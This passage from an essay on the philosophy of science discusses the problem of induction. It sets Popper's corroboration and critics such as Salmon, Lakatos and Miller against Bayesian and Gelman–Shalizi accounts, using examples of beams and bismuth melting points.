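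Popper argues in *Objective Knowledge* that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory because it has come out best from critical discussion so far. He adds that this isn't a reason to expect success, since there are no such reasons. Salmon objected that a theory may be the best one to go on investigating, because it is bold and has survived many tests, without being the best one to rely on when building a bridge.

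David Miller defends the harder line in an exchange of letters with his critic Jonathan Lieberson in *The New York Review of Books*. As the two present the issue, Miller considers it "utterly pointless" to ask for a justification of falsificationism's success. Lieberson replies that he asked for reasons to adopt the method, not for proof, and that he thinks the request perfectly sensible.

Miller's position is consistent, and it causes few problems in everyday cases, because a person who must act on some theory does well to avoid those that have already failed. The difficulty comes in choosing between theories that have not failed. One rival to the ordinary theory of how beams behave agrees with it up to midnight tonight but predicts that all beams will be half as strong from then on. Both theories have passed every test anyone has ever made. An engineer would choose the ordinary theory without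 hesitation, but the record of tests gives her no reason to do so. A Popperian may sensibly refuse to consider the rival because it is ad hoc, but it is not obvious why that should make it less likely to be true.

Imre Lakatos saw the same gap. In his essay for a 1974 volume on Popper's philosophy, he argued that without some principle connecting corroboration with progress towards the truth, science is only a game with strict rules. He asked Popper to accept a "whiff" of inductivism, in the form of a conjecture that better corroborated theories tend to be closer to the truth. In his reply in the same volume, Popper conceded that there may be such a whiff in the realist assumption that reality is in some respects like its scientific description, but he denied that this assumption could be used to justify particular predictions.

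Lakatos's principle faces Hume's problem, as does any principle of induction, and it needs a workable notion of closeness to the truth. In 1974, Miller and the logician Pavel Tichý independently showed that by Popper's definition of this notion, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory.

The Bayesian is not much better off. As with green and grue, she can prefer the ordinary theory of beams to its midnight rival only by giving it a higher prior, and Bayes' rule doesn't justify that prior. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) quotes the statistician Bradley Efron, who calls doing Bayesian statistics without prior information "the most important unresolved problem in statistical inference". Hawthorne answers that scientists argue about plausibility all the time, using thought experiments and broad empirical considerations,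 and that their priors are far from mere whims. That description is fair, but scientists' arguments draw on what they have already learned about the world.

Gelman and Shalizi think the anti-inductivist view is "pretty much right". On their account, conclusions about unobserved cases follow deductively from a model's assumptions together with the data. A pollster can draw conclusions about voters she never met because she sampled at random and can apply the mathematics of random sampling. They borrow an example from Norton to show that the assumptions are usually local. A chemist needs only a few samples to generalise about the melting point of bismuth, because she can rely on what chemists know about the uniformity of elements and doesn't have to assume that nature as a whole is uniform.

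That describes scientific practice better than either a universal rule of induction or a refusal to generalise. It explains why a few samples of bismuth support a generalisation better than a few ravens do. But "samples of a pure element melt at the same temperature" is also a strict law, which chemists believe after examining a limited number of samples. They can test it as severely as Popper would want, but when they then rely on it for the next sample, they are treating its survival of those tests as a reason to expect it to hold again.
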